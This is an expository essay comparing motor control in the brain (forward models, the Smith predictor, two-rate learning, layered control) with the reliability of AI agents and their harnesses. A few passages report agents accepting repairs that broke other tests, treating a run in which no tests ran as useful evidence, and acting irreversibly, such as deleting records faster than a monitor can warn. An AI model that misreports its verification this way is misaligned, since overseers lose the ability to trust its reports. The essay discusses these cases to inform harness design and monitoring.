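Suppose each review corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers (*f*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*s*). A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 73%, but one that starts at 90% drops to 89.5% because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Repeated reviews bring both models towards *f*/(*f* + *s*), or about 89%. If a reliable test rejects every harmful revision, *s* becomes zero, and the better model improves from 90% to 94% in the first round.

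Models have changed a good deal since 2023, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes self-correction partway through an answer as routine. This helps with slips such as a dropped minus sign, which a model can catch on a second look. It helps less with a misconception, because the review starts from the same false belief as the answer. If reasoning removes slips but leaves misconceptions in place, long reasoning should make a model's remaining errors more consistent, which matches the finding described earlier.

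Zhang and colleagues' full harness provides more recent evidence about agents that can run their work. With the improved harness, agents sometimes accepted a repair that fixed one test and broke others, or treated a failed command as useful evidence. The full harness caught many of these cases before submission. Agents using it solved on average about 5 more tasks in 100 than those using the improved harness, and the runs cost about 18% more. But the full harness combined the model's checks of its own steps with outside evidence such as failed commands, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Most of the researchers' examples involve something the model could not have known by rereading its own answer.

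### Do errors simply compound?

The need for correction depends on how quickly errors accumulate without it. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun popularised the argument that long answers from language models are bound to fail if every token carries the same small risk of error. The same reasoning underlies pessimistic estimates of reliability on long tasks, where errors accumulate over steps instead of tokens.

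Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens are not equally important. Many just complete a phrase, and a small slip in one of them changes nothing. Errors matter at a few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical step. One measurement they cite found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and studies that changed words to mislead a model found that 5% to 10% of well-chosen tokens were enough. For an answer with *n* tokens, of which *k* are key, they write the chance that it is correct as approximately

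(1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*),

where *e*_key and *e*_non are the error rates of key and other tokens. They expect *e*_non to approach zero as the context grows.

What this implies for long answers depends on how fast *k* grows. Suppose key tokens are wrong 1% of the time and other errors are harmless:

| Number of key tokens | 1,000-token answer is right | 10,000-token answer is right |
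|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.004% | practically never |
| 9% of the total | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the total | 73% | 37% |
| Never more than 90 | 40% | 40% |

If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the decay is slower but still exponential. To avoid exponential decay, *k* has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions. The figures of 5% to 10% are shares, so they don't support this hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that no one has yet measured *k* and both error rates together on one benchmark.

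Concentrating errors in a few tokens does not by itself make an answer more reliable either. A 1,000-token answer that contains ten fatal errors on average has roughly the same chance of being right whether the risk is spread over every token or confined to 90 of them. Concentration helps someone who can find those 90 tokens, because checking them takes far less work than checking all 1,000.

Arbuzov and colleagues also explain why an early mistake can be hard to notice. After a model makes a wrong choice at a key token, it continues consistently with that choice, so the result is fluent but wrong. An agent that blames the wrong file for a fault may likewise make twenty tidy edits to it. Feedback is most useful just after such a choice, before the agent has built on it.

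### Where the comparison breaks down

An arm that misses a cup by two centimetres can move two centimetres, or only one if the signal is uncertain. Many of an agent's choices don't allow partial corrections. An agent that edits the wrong file can't correct 80% of the difference between that file and the right one, so the gain in the equation for delay has no obvious meaning. The agent can measure error by counting failed tests, but the count doesn't show how much of the program must change, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten may need one small change or a completely new design.

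This is also where Du and Chan's account runs into difficulty. They assume that a small error in the model's output causes a small change in the controller's action. That is true if the model sets a target temperature, but not if it picks which of several control programs to run, because then the smallest possible error is a wrong program. One advantage of discrete errors is that they can disappear completely in a single step, whereas the loop in the table only makes its error smaller and smaller.

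Feedback can also correct an error only if a later action can make up for the earlier one. Nobody can steer a dart after it leaves the hand, and many of the actions available to an agent on a computer are just as irreversible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes a database table without asking for confirmation. They warn that an agent operating a screen may click "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". A harness that can return to an earlier state, such as Zhang and colleagues' full harness, can restore only what it has saved.

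Delay is more dangerous when an agent acts quickly. If a monitoring system takes five minutes to raise an alarm and the agent takes one action per second, it can delete 300 customer records before the first warning. A low gain would not have saved the records, because each deletion is already complete. The harness has to slow the agent down or check such actions before they run.

Finally, an agent may ignore the feedback or misread it. If it repeats its old plan, the gain in the equation is zero and the error doesn't change. If it misreads the result and changes the program in the wrong direction, the gain is negative and the error grows. A spinal reflex can't ignore a signal as an agent can, but it can respond wrongly. If the floor slides under a standing person, the ankle muscles stretch, and resisting the stretch helps the person stay upright. If the floor tilts, the same muscles can stretch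 by a similar amount, but resisting would tip the person over. Kurtzer describes how the long-latency response differs between the two cases despite the similar stretch.

Zhang and colleagues found a software version of this in their logs. An agent with the improved harness sometimes selected no tests and treated the result as useful evidence. A report of "no failures" looks the same whether a hundred tests passed or none ran, so the harness should also report how many tests ran.

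## Predicting the results of one's own actions

A controller that receives late signals can stay stable by making small corrections, but this makes it slow. Prediction can avoid this trade-off. The brain issues the commands that move the hand, so it can estimate where the hand is now before any signal from the hand arrives.

### A forward model, step by step

A forward model learns to predict the results of an action. An inverse model computes the command that would produce a desired movement. *Consensus Paper. Cerebellar Reserve* places both in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

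Suppose a hand is moving towards a cup at one metre per second and signals about its position arrive 100 milliseconds late. The latest signal puts the hand 20 centimetres from where it started. A forward model would deal with the delay as follows:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the forward model.
2. The forward model predicts the result. The commands of the last 100 milliseconds should have carried the hand another 10 centimetres, so it should now be at 30.
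3. The brain steers from the predicted position instead of the outdated one.
4. A tenth of a second later, the signal for that moment arrives. It puts the hand at 28 centimetres, so the prediction was 2 centimetres too high.

The brain can use this mismatch, called the sensory prediction error, in two ways. It can correct the current movement at once by revising its estimate of where the hand is. It can also update the forward model, which it needs to do if the hand falls short on one reach after another, perhaps because the person has put on a heavy watch. After a single knock from a passer-by, the brain should correct the movement but barely change the model.

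*Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that the command itself contributes to the prediction. Volunteers moved a cursor by pushing on a handle that stayed still. The researchers then made the cursor travel at an angle to the target and told the volunteers to ignore the cursor. They adapted to the angle without meaning to, although their hands never moved. But their muscles and skin could still sense the force, so the command was not the only possible source of information.

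Some theories treat predictions and commands as the same thing. *Predictive coding and motor control* describes one in which a strong prediction that a toe will wiggle makes it wiggle. Whichever theory is right, prediction can't replace sensation for long. The same essay describes Ian Waterman, who lost the sense of his body's position at 19. He taught himself to walk and write by watching his limbs, but he collapsed if the room went dark while he was standing.

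### The Smith predictor

Engineers have used forward models against delay since the 1950s, when Otto Smith devised a controller for slow industrial processes. *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* describes its two loops. The inner loop feeds each command to a model of the process, which immediately estimates the current state. The outer loop brings in the real measurement, which is late. The controller holds back a copy of the model's estimate for the same length of time, so that it can compare the two. It then acts on

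predicted current state + (late measurement − prediction for that same moment).

If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the process, the bracketed term is zero and the controller can act as if there were no delay. Otherwise the term contains whatever the model did not predict.

The table applies this to the loop from the previous section, with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two steps. A push moves the hand 10 centimetres off course. In the last two rows, the hand moves further than the model predicts, as can happen just after someone puts down a heavy tool.

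| | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 10 | 10.0 | −6.0 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 |
| Accurate model | 10 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand moves 1.5 times as far as predicted | 10 | 10.0 | −4.4 | −0.2 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| Hand moves 2.5 times as far as predicted | 10 | 10.0 | −14.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | −23.6 |

With an accurate model, the hand is almost back on course two steps after the signal of the push arrives. The model can't shorten the two steps the signal takes to arrive, because a copy of one's own commands contains no information about a push from outside.

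The bottom row shows why a wrong model can be dangerous. By step 3 the hand has overshot by 10 centimetres, but the model estimates that it is still 2 centimetres short, so the controller keeps pushing the same way. Feedback showing the overshoot arrives late, and the correction is then too strong. In this example, the swings grow once the hand moves more than about 2.1 times as far as predicted. The controller also needs an estimate of the feedback delay. *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* therefore describes a Smith predictor as having two forward models, one of the limb and one of the delay.

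In 1993 Chris Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum works as a Smith predictor. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues tested the idea in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (2020), which compared 11 people with cerebellar damage to 11 healthy people of similar age. Everyone moved a cursor with the elbow to follow a dot that moved unpredictably. When the researchers made the cursor travel 35% more or less than the hand, both groups adjusted by similar amounts, so the patients could still use visual feedback.

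In the mathematical models that Zimmet and colleagues preferred, healthy people accounted for their own movement with no delay, which is faster than any sensory signal. The patients did so with a delay of 141 to 183 milliseconds, about as long as vision takes. One would expect this difference if the patients had lost a working forward model. The zero delay is an estimate, however. A model that gave healthy people a delay of about 39 milliseconds fitted slightly better, but the researchers set it aside because it needed an extra parameter.

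It is also uncertain how closely the cerebellum's predictor resembles the body. In *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control*, a simulated cerebellum learned to control an eye reflex, but it became a general compensator for lag and bore little resemblance to a model of the eye.

### Weighing prediction against sensation

Predictions and sensations both contain errors, so the best estimate usually lies between them. If the errors are independent, each source should be weighted in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by the variance of its errors.

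Suppose the forward model predicts that the hand is at 30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1, and vision indicates 33, with a standard deviation of 2. The reliabilities (inverse variances) are 1 and 0.25, so the prediction gets 80% of the weight and vision 20%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 33 = 30.6 centimetres. Its standard deviation is 0.89, smaller than that of either source.

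The weights should change with the circumstances. Vision should get less weight in dim light, and the prediction should get less weight when a tool is unfamiliar. Zimmet and colleagues explain their patients' reliance on vision in this way, since damage to the cerebellum makes the sense of the moving arm less reliable. *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* extends the idea to learning by proposing that such a combined estimate determines how much people adapt. One reason for the proposal is that unconscious adaptation levels off when disturbances get large, whereas older theories predict that it grows in proportion to the error.

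### Learning to expect a force

*Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) provides the classic evidence that people learn to predict forces. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and made 10-centimetre reaches in eight directions. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. If the hand moved to the right at half a metre per second, the robot pushed it to the left with about 5 newtons and towards the body with 5.6. The robot applied no force while the hand was still, so nobody could feel before moving whether it would push.

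At first the force bent the reaches into hooks, as people veered off course, stopped and then moved back to the target. Over the course of 1,000 reaches in the force field, the paths became nearly straight again. Some people reported intense effort during the first 250 reaches, but by the end many said they no longer felt the field.

Straight paths could mean that people had learned to predict the force, or that they had, for example, stiffened their arms to resist any push. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi therefore switched the force off on a few random reaches. A stiff arm should still have moved straight, but the hand curved the other way, roughly in a mirror image of the first errors, as if pushing against a force that was no longer there. These after-effects grew with practice.

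The after-effects also appeared when people reached in a part of the workspace where they had never felt the force, so they had learned more than a list of positions and the force at each one. The pattern of transfer suggested that they had learned the force in terms of their joints and muscles rather than directions in the room.

The internal model that Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi describe is, strictly speaking, a model of the commands that would counter the force, so it is closer to an inverse model than to a forward model. The after-effects show that the nervous system anticipates the force, but they do not show how it stores this knowledge. The exact shape of the after-effects is also disputed. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* derived from standard theories that the after-effects should be a mirror image, and found that those of 22 people were not.

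Mice show similar learning. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) describes an experiment in which mice moved a joystick 75 times normally, then 100 times against a sideways force, then 75 times without it. The mice learned to steer against the force and showed an after-effect when it stopped.

Mathis, Mathis and Uchida (2017), in *Somatosensory Cortex Plays an Essential Role in Forelimb Motor Adaptation in Mice*, used light to silence the part of the cortex that processes touch and body position. According to a summary from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, silencing this area while the force was on eliminated both adaptation to the force and the after-effect. The mice could still move the joystick and learn from rewards. Silencing the area after they had partly adapted did not disturb what they had learned, so they needed it to update their predictions but not to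 use them.

### Two speeds of learning

People often unlearn and relearn a force faster than they learned it the first time, which is hard to explain if they learn at a single fixed rate. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, proposed that two processes learn from the same errors. The fast process responds strongly to an error but soon forgets, while the slow one responds weakly and remembers. If *f* is the force on a given reach and *x* is the force for which the person compensates, the model is

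*e*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) − *x*(*n*)

*x*(*n*) = *x*_fast(*n*) + *x*_slow(*n*)

*x*_fast(*n* + 1) = 0.59 *x*_fast(*n*) + 0.21 *e*(*n*)

*x*_slow(*n* + 1) = 0.992 *x*_slow(*n*) + 0.02 *e*(*n*).

From one reach to the next, the fast process loses 41% of what it has learned and the slow process loses 0.8%. These values best fitted the experiment.

The model makes a surprising prediction. Suppose someone practises in one force field for a long time and then makes 15 reaches in the opposite field. After that, the robot guides the hand along a straight channel, so that there is no error to learn from. With *f* = 1 for the first field and *f* = −1 for the second, the equations give:

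| | Slow process | Fast process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After long practice in the first field | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 15 reaches in the opposite field | 0.27 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| After 3 reaches in the channel | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| After 12 reaches in the channel | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| After 60 reaches in the channel | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The fast process masks what was learned first but does not erase it. When the fast process fades, the old compensation returns without new practice. Smith and colleagues observed this rebound in 14 people, who began to push against the first field again in the channel. They pushed hardest after 10 to 20 reaches, then gradually stopped. A model with a single learning rate predicted no such return.

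Sing and Smith (2010), in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, gave the model a harder test by using the unchanged parameters from the earlier experiment to predict how much practice in one field would slow learning in the opposite one. The model correctly predicted that the slowing would level off after 15 to 40 practice reaches. Sing and Smith measured the slowing over 25 reaches, starting once people had unlearned the first field and were performing as they had at the start. People who had practised the first field long enough for the slowing to level off learned the second only about half as well as people had learned the first.

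Random disturbances seem to interfere mostly with the fast process. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation*, Foray, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a rapid shaking force of 0, 3 or 7 newtons to the force field. People learned less when the shaking was stronger, but they forgot what they had learned at a similar rate. In the fitted model, the shaking reduced the fast process and left the slow one largely intact.

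Two processes are probably too few to describe all motor learning. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* argues that skills such as skiing, which take months to learn and last for years, also require slower processes. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that unconscious adaptation itself has several parts with different goals.

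### Does good control require a model?

Some control theorists make a stronger claim, that a successful controller must contain a model. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that if a controller can cancel the effects of a certain class of outside disturbances, then under suitable assumptions it contains a model of whatever produces them. For example, a boat's autopilot needs only a stored number to cancel a steady sideways current, but to cancel a swell that rises and falls every ten seconds, it needs an internal process that repeats at the same rate.

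A model here is a system in which each state stands for a group of states of the real system. If the model starts in the state that stands for the real system's current state, then after both change, the model's new state stands for the real system's new state.

The assumptions are demanding. The source of the disturbances must follow its own rules, unaffected by the controller. The controller must eventually bring the system to the target from any starting point and keep it there. Once the system is there, the controller must in effect run without depending on new input. Baltieri and colleagues find a further assumption in the standard proof hard to justify.

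The principle therefore gives little reason to think that a reliable AI agent must contain a forward model. It concerns disturbances that the agent cannot influence, whereas a forward model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Agents also rarely succeed from every starting point. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent has a useful model of its actions.

### World models and models of text

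In AI, the closest counterpart of a forward model is a world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change after an action. A planning program can use it to compare sequences of actions without carrying them out, then take the first step of the best sequence, observe the real result and plan again. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned such a model for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules.

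A planner that uses a world model to search for the best predicted result tends to choose plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 2.5. Searching more plans increases this overestimate. Replanning after every step limits the harm from these errors, unless the first step is irreversible.

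Language models first learn to predict text that other people wrote, not the results of their own actions. Developers train them to use tools and complete tasks only later. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with the brain, where prediction developed as an aid to controlling the body. The title compares Descartes's division of mind from body to the separation in AI agents between the model, which produces text, and the harness, which engineers build to turn that text into actions.

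Starting from text saves an agent a very long process of trial and error, because written records already contain the results of other people's attempts, such as working programs and standard procedures. But they contain much less information about what will happen when this particular agent uses a given tool. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that such agents can talk fluently about a plan while having a poor idea of whether it is feasible or how to recover if it fails.

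A harness could require an agent to state the result it expects before running each command. If the agent predicts that forty tests will run and the report lists none, the mismatch reveals a problem that checking only for failures would miss.

### When actions change what the model sees

A network that learns from recordings of skilled behaviour can cause its own distribution shift. Suppose it learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which mostly show the car in the middle of its lane. When a small mistake makes the car drift towards the edge, the network's input is a view that was rare in its training data, so another mistake is more likely.

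The cost depends on whether the system can recover. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step as long as it is on familiar ground. The table compares a system that does everything wrong after its first slip with one that is back on course after five bad steps:

| Length of task | Average bad steps, no recovery | Average bad steps, recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 steps | 18.8 | 1.0 |
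| 1,000 steps | 368 | 5.0 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples the number of bad steps, because a slip is more likely to occur and spoils more steps when it does.

The remedy is to train the system on situations that its own actions produce. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. Reinforcement learning can do something similar without an expert, by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Both methods add the learner's own mistakes, and ways of recovering from them, to the training data.

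*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that this kind of training reduces the problem but does not remove it. The harness still controls much of what happens, including what the agent remembers and when it stops, so a model that learned to recover under one harness may meet unfamiliar situations under another.

### Knowing when a prediction is likely to be wrong

Weighing a prediction against other evidence works only if one knows how reliable the prediction is. In the earlier example, suppose the forward model's true standard deviation is 6 centimetres, but the brain still treats it as 1 and gives the prediction 80% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 4.8 centimetres, more than twice that of vision alone, so the brain would do better to ignore the prediction.

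Recent evidence on whether language models can judge their own reliability is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in newer models, but better discrimination on only one of their two benchmarks.

Models also differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

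Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 59%, it also gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so 28% of all its answers are wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, which is under 3% of its total.

A high rate does not prove that a model has no internal sign of doubt. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only help the score, and a model trained on such tests may learn to guess when it is unsure. A low rate can also mislead, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The figures are most useful alongside the share of questions each model gets right.

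### What happens after training

Each movement produces a sensation within a fraction of a second, and a mismatch between that sensation and the body's prediction can change the next prediction. Most deployed AI models do not learn in this way. As Mathis puts it, the usual cycle of training, testing and deployment is "inherently not adaptive". Once a model is in use, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Similarly, the mice whose sensory cortex was silent after they had partly adapted could use what they had learned but not add to it.

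An agent can still adapt during a task, because the results of its actions become part of the text it works from. If a command fails because a folder has an unusual name, the agent can use the right name from then on. This is a little like the fast process in Smith and colleagues' two-rate model, since the agent responds quickly and loses the information when the session ends, unless the harness saves it. But in the two-rate model, every error also trains the slow process. An agent's error changes its weights only if the developer collects it and uses it in later training, so the agent may repeat the same mistake with many customers.

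Fixed weights have advantages. A developer can test a model once and know that every customer is using the same one. Nobody can corrupt it for other users by feeding it false results. Constant learning would also cause after-effects. People who had adapted to the robot's force reached crookedly as soon as the force stopped, and a model that had adjusted its weights to one company's unusual software could make errors at the next company with normal software.

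## Fast and slow layers of control

Animals face some problems that need an immediate response, such as a slip on wet ground, and others that take thought, such as finding a way around a fallen tree. Nervous systems handle both with layered control, in which fast, simple loops keep the body steady and slower, more flexible loops direct the fast ones. Roboticists have built machines this way since the 1980s, and a group of neuroscientists and engineers now recommends layered control as a remedy for brittle AI.

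### From the spinal cord to the cortex

Much of what neuroscientists know about these layers comes from animals that have lost the upper ones. Merel and colleagues review these experiments, starting with the lowest layer. A spinal cord with no connection to the brain can still respond to touch, coordinate several joints and produce the rhythm of walking. Cats without a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, can also walk. Depending on where the surgeon made the cut, they walk spontaneously or only when an experimenter stimulates a particular area of the brainstem.

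Cats and dogs often behave almost normally after recovering from surgery that removes only the cortex, the outer sheet of the cerebrum. In 1938 David Rioch described one such cat, which would walk into a corner and, for the first few days, keep pushing its head against the wall. Later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched an obstacle. Male rodents without a cortex can also mate and father pups.

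The cortex seems to matter most for delicate or unrehearsed movements. Rodents with damage to the motor cortex on both sides crossed a stable obstacle course about as well as healthy ones, but could not adapt quickly when the course shifted unexpectedly. Primates depend more on the cortex, and this difference confused early researchers. In the late 19th century, Friedrich Goltz showed animals that moved quite well without any cortex, while David Ferrier found that a monkey became partly paralysed after losing only its motor cortex. People who have a stroke in the motor cortex usually regain much of their movement but not their fine skills.

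Signals between the cortex and lower levels take several routes and travel in both directions, although these experiments might suggest a chain of command in which the cortex gives orders and lower levels carry them out. Signals about hunger and other drives reach the brainstem both directly and through the basal ganglia or the frontal cortex, and in monkeys and humans the cortex has substantial direct connections to the spinal cord. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* objects to a strict hierarchy mainly because the cortex and the structures beneath it constrain each other, over different timescales.

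The upper layers can also train the lower ones. Merel and colleagues describe rats that learned a complicated sequence of movements to solve a task. The rats could still perform it after losing the motor cortex, but rats that lacked a motor cortex from the start could not learn it. One interpretation is that the cortex produces the movement at first and trains lower structures to produce it. This isn't settled, because other findings suggest that the cortex stores some patterns that first arose in lower structures.

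### Fast nerves and detailed nerves

In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019), Nakahira, Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for having layers of different speeds. Their argument starts with axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's impulses. Thick axons carry impulses faster than thin ones and can fire more often, but they take up more room.

Suppose a nerve has a fixed cross-section. Doubling the radius of every axon halves the delay and doubles the amount of information each axon can carry. But only a quarter as many axons now fit, so the nerve as a whole carries half as much. In Nakahira and colleagues' notation,

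*R* = *λT*,

where *T* is the delay, *R* is the number of bits the nerve can carry per unit of time, and *λ* depends on the space and energy available. The exact form depends on how neurons encode information. If they use their average firing rate instead of the timing of single impulses, for example, the nerve carries about half as much for the same delay.

Two nerves that help keep the eyes on target show the contrast between fast and slow control. The vestibular nerve, which carries head-movement signals from the inner ear, has about 20,000 axons with an average diameter of 3 micrometres. The optic nerve has about a million axons with an average diameter of 0.6 micrometres. The vestibular nerve drives the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against a head movement after about 10 milliseconds. Following a moving object by sight takes about 100 milliseconds, although much of this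 delay comes from the long route through the cortex, not from the thin axons.

If you hold your head still and move a hand from side to side, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second. If you shake your head instead and keep the hand still, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 cycles per second, according to Nakahira and colleagues.

### How the errors add up

Their main example is a mountain biker trying to stay on a trail. At each step, a bump or a bend can push the bike up to one unit off course. If the controller acts with a total delay of *T* steps and can send *R* bits per step, the smallest worst-case error it can guarantee is

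max(0, *T*) + 1/(2^*R* − 1).

The first term is the error caused by delay. With a delay of three steps, three pushes in the same direction can move the bike three units before any correction takes effect. This term is zero if the rider can see a bend early enough to make up for the delay.

The second term is the error caused by coarse signals. With *R* bits, the controller can choose among 2^*R* corrections. Let *e* be the largest error that can remain after a correction. The next push can raise it to *e* + 1, and the best set of corrections then divides it by 2^*R*. So *e* = (*e* + 1)/2^*R*, which gives *e* = 1/(2^*R* − 1). This error is 1 with one bit, 0.14 with three and 0.03 with five.

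A rider must handle bumps, which come without warning, and bends, which are visible in advance. In the model, a reflex layer handles the bumps and a planning layer handles the bends, and the two layers' errors add together. The table applies the formula with settings that Nakahira and colleagues use: each nerve carries 0.1 bits per step for every step of delay, the rider sees bends 100 steps ahead, and bumps and bends are equally large.

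| Delay in reflex layer | Delay in planning layer | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (fast, coarse) | 3.8 (fast, coarse) | 7.1 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| 100 (slow, detailed) | 100 (slow, detailed) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 5.3 (compromise) | 5.3 (compromise) | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| 3.8 (fast, coarse) | 100 (slow, detailed) | 7.1 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

Pairing a fast reflex nerve with a detailed planning nerve gives an error about 27% lower than using two nerves of the best single type. Nakahira and colleagues call this a "diversity-enabled sweet spot". *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) also applies the idea to the immune system, which has a fast general response and a slower one that targets a particular invader.

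Every row of the table has two layers, so the result does not show that two layers are better than one. The study's supplement, *Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs*, also makes clear that mixed nerves can't do worse than identical ones in this comparison, because the mixed design includes the option of two identical nerves. The model does show how large the gain is and that it comes from giving each layer a job that suits its speed. If the rider could not see ahead, both layers would work best with the same type of nerve, and mixing types would bring no gain.

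### The steering game

Nakahira and colleagues tested parts of this model on four people who used a gaming wheel to follow a trail on a screen. In one condition, a motor jolted the wheel for half a second at a time while the trail stayed straight. In another, the trail turned abruptly by 10 to 80 degrees. In a third, both happened together.

If the layers work independently, the error in the third condition should be about the sum of the errors in the other two. The sum and the measured error had a correlation of 0.57, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. This is only modest support for independence, because the sum accounts for about a third of the variation in the measured error, and a test with four people could easily miss a real difference.

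The supplement reports that steering lagged about 1,000 milliseconds behind turns in the trail and 367 milliseconds behind jolts, although it labels the two tasks inconsistently in one place. Jolts therefore got a faster response, but the measurement doesn't show that this response was mostly a reflex rather than quick voluntary steering. Spinal reflexes begin within 50 milliseconds. The 367-millisecond lag is the delay at which the whole response best matched the whole jolt, so the response must have begun earlier than that.

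In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or showed the trail up to 0.8 seconds earlier, and they limited the wheel to between 2 and 128 positions. They then combined the two changes so that finer control came with more delay, as it does in a nerve. The combined error was roughly the sum of the separate errors, and people did best with moderate delay and moderately fine control.

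Neither experiment tested the prediction that a mix of fast and slow layers reduces people's errors, because researchers can't change the nerves in a volunteer's arm. The support for it comes from the model, though the anatomy of the eye's two nerves is consistent with it. Nakahira and colleagues also point out that the layers would interfere with each other on a real trail, since a bump that shakes the head makes it harder to see the next bend.

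### Constraints that deconstrain

John Doyle, a control theorist who took part in the steering study, has spent decades studying how layers with different jobs work together. He thinks good designs rely on "constraints that deconstrain", rules that restrict how the parts of a system connect and so leave people or evolution free to change the parts themselves.

Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, illustrate this with clothes. Suppose a wardrobe has ten types of garment, such as socks, sweaters and coats, and ten garments of each type. If an outfit must contain one garment of each type, worn in its usual place, the wardrobe allows ten billion (10¹⁰) outfits. Without that rule, it allows about 10³⁰ heaps of clothes, but only one heap in 10²⁰ is an outfit. Although the rule excludes almost every combination, anyone who follows it can change one garment without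 reconsidering the others.

An operating system gives each program its own set of memory addresses and maps them to physical memory. A program can't use any other addresses, so the rest of the memory is protected if the program fails or is attacked. This restriction is one reason people can install thousands of programs that were developed independently. Reflexes may play a comparable part in the body. If the spinal cord handles withdrawal from pain and small corrections of posture, the cortex can plan a route without attending to each step.

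Doyle and Csete suggest that layers are necessary for balancing efficiency against robustness. They base this claim on how often layers appear in biology and technology, and call it plausible but speculative.

### Robust and fragile at once

A rule that everything depends on is also a weak point. A coat is useless if its shoulder seam fails, however good the cloth. Viruses reproduce by taking over the machinery that all cells use to make proteins, and addictive drugs do the same to the brain's general reward system. *Protocol based architectures* (2007), a summary of another essay by the pair, draws the same parallel between the internet's rules and the rules that let organisms use each other's genes.

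The internet shows how robustness against one danger can leave a system open to another. Doyle and Csete explain that its designers wanted a small network of trusted users to survive physical attacks on the hardware. Today the hardware is more reliable than the software, and the software is more trustworthy than many of the users. The design could route messages around a destroyed cable, but it had little protection against users who sent harmful messages.

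For simple feedback loops, a theorem shows that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Engineers sometimes call it the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. The delayed loop from the section on feedback, with a gain of 0.5 and a delay of one step, is an example. If a disturbance rises and falls once every 60 steps, the loop reduces its effect to about a fifth of what it would be without correction. But the loop doubles the effect of a disturbance that repeats every six steps, because each correction arrives when the disturbance has begun to change direction. Tests that used only slow disturbances would miss this problem.

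Csete and Doyle, in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, add that the elaborate controls that make a system robust are mostly invisible in normal operation and may become noticeable only in a rare cascading failure. This weakens a good track record as evidence that an AI agent is reliable. A thousand runs without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and that figure applies only to similar conditions.

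### From Brooks's robots to learned layers

In Brooks's subsumption architecture, the lowest layer can run a simple behaviour by itself, such as keeping a robot from hitting things. The designer then adds layers that make the robot wander and explore, each of which works by adjusting the layers below it. If an upper layer fails, the robot loses the behaviour that layer added but still avoids obstacles, much as a cat without a cortex can still walk.

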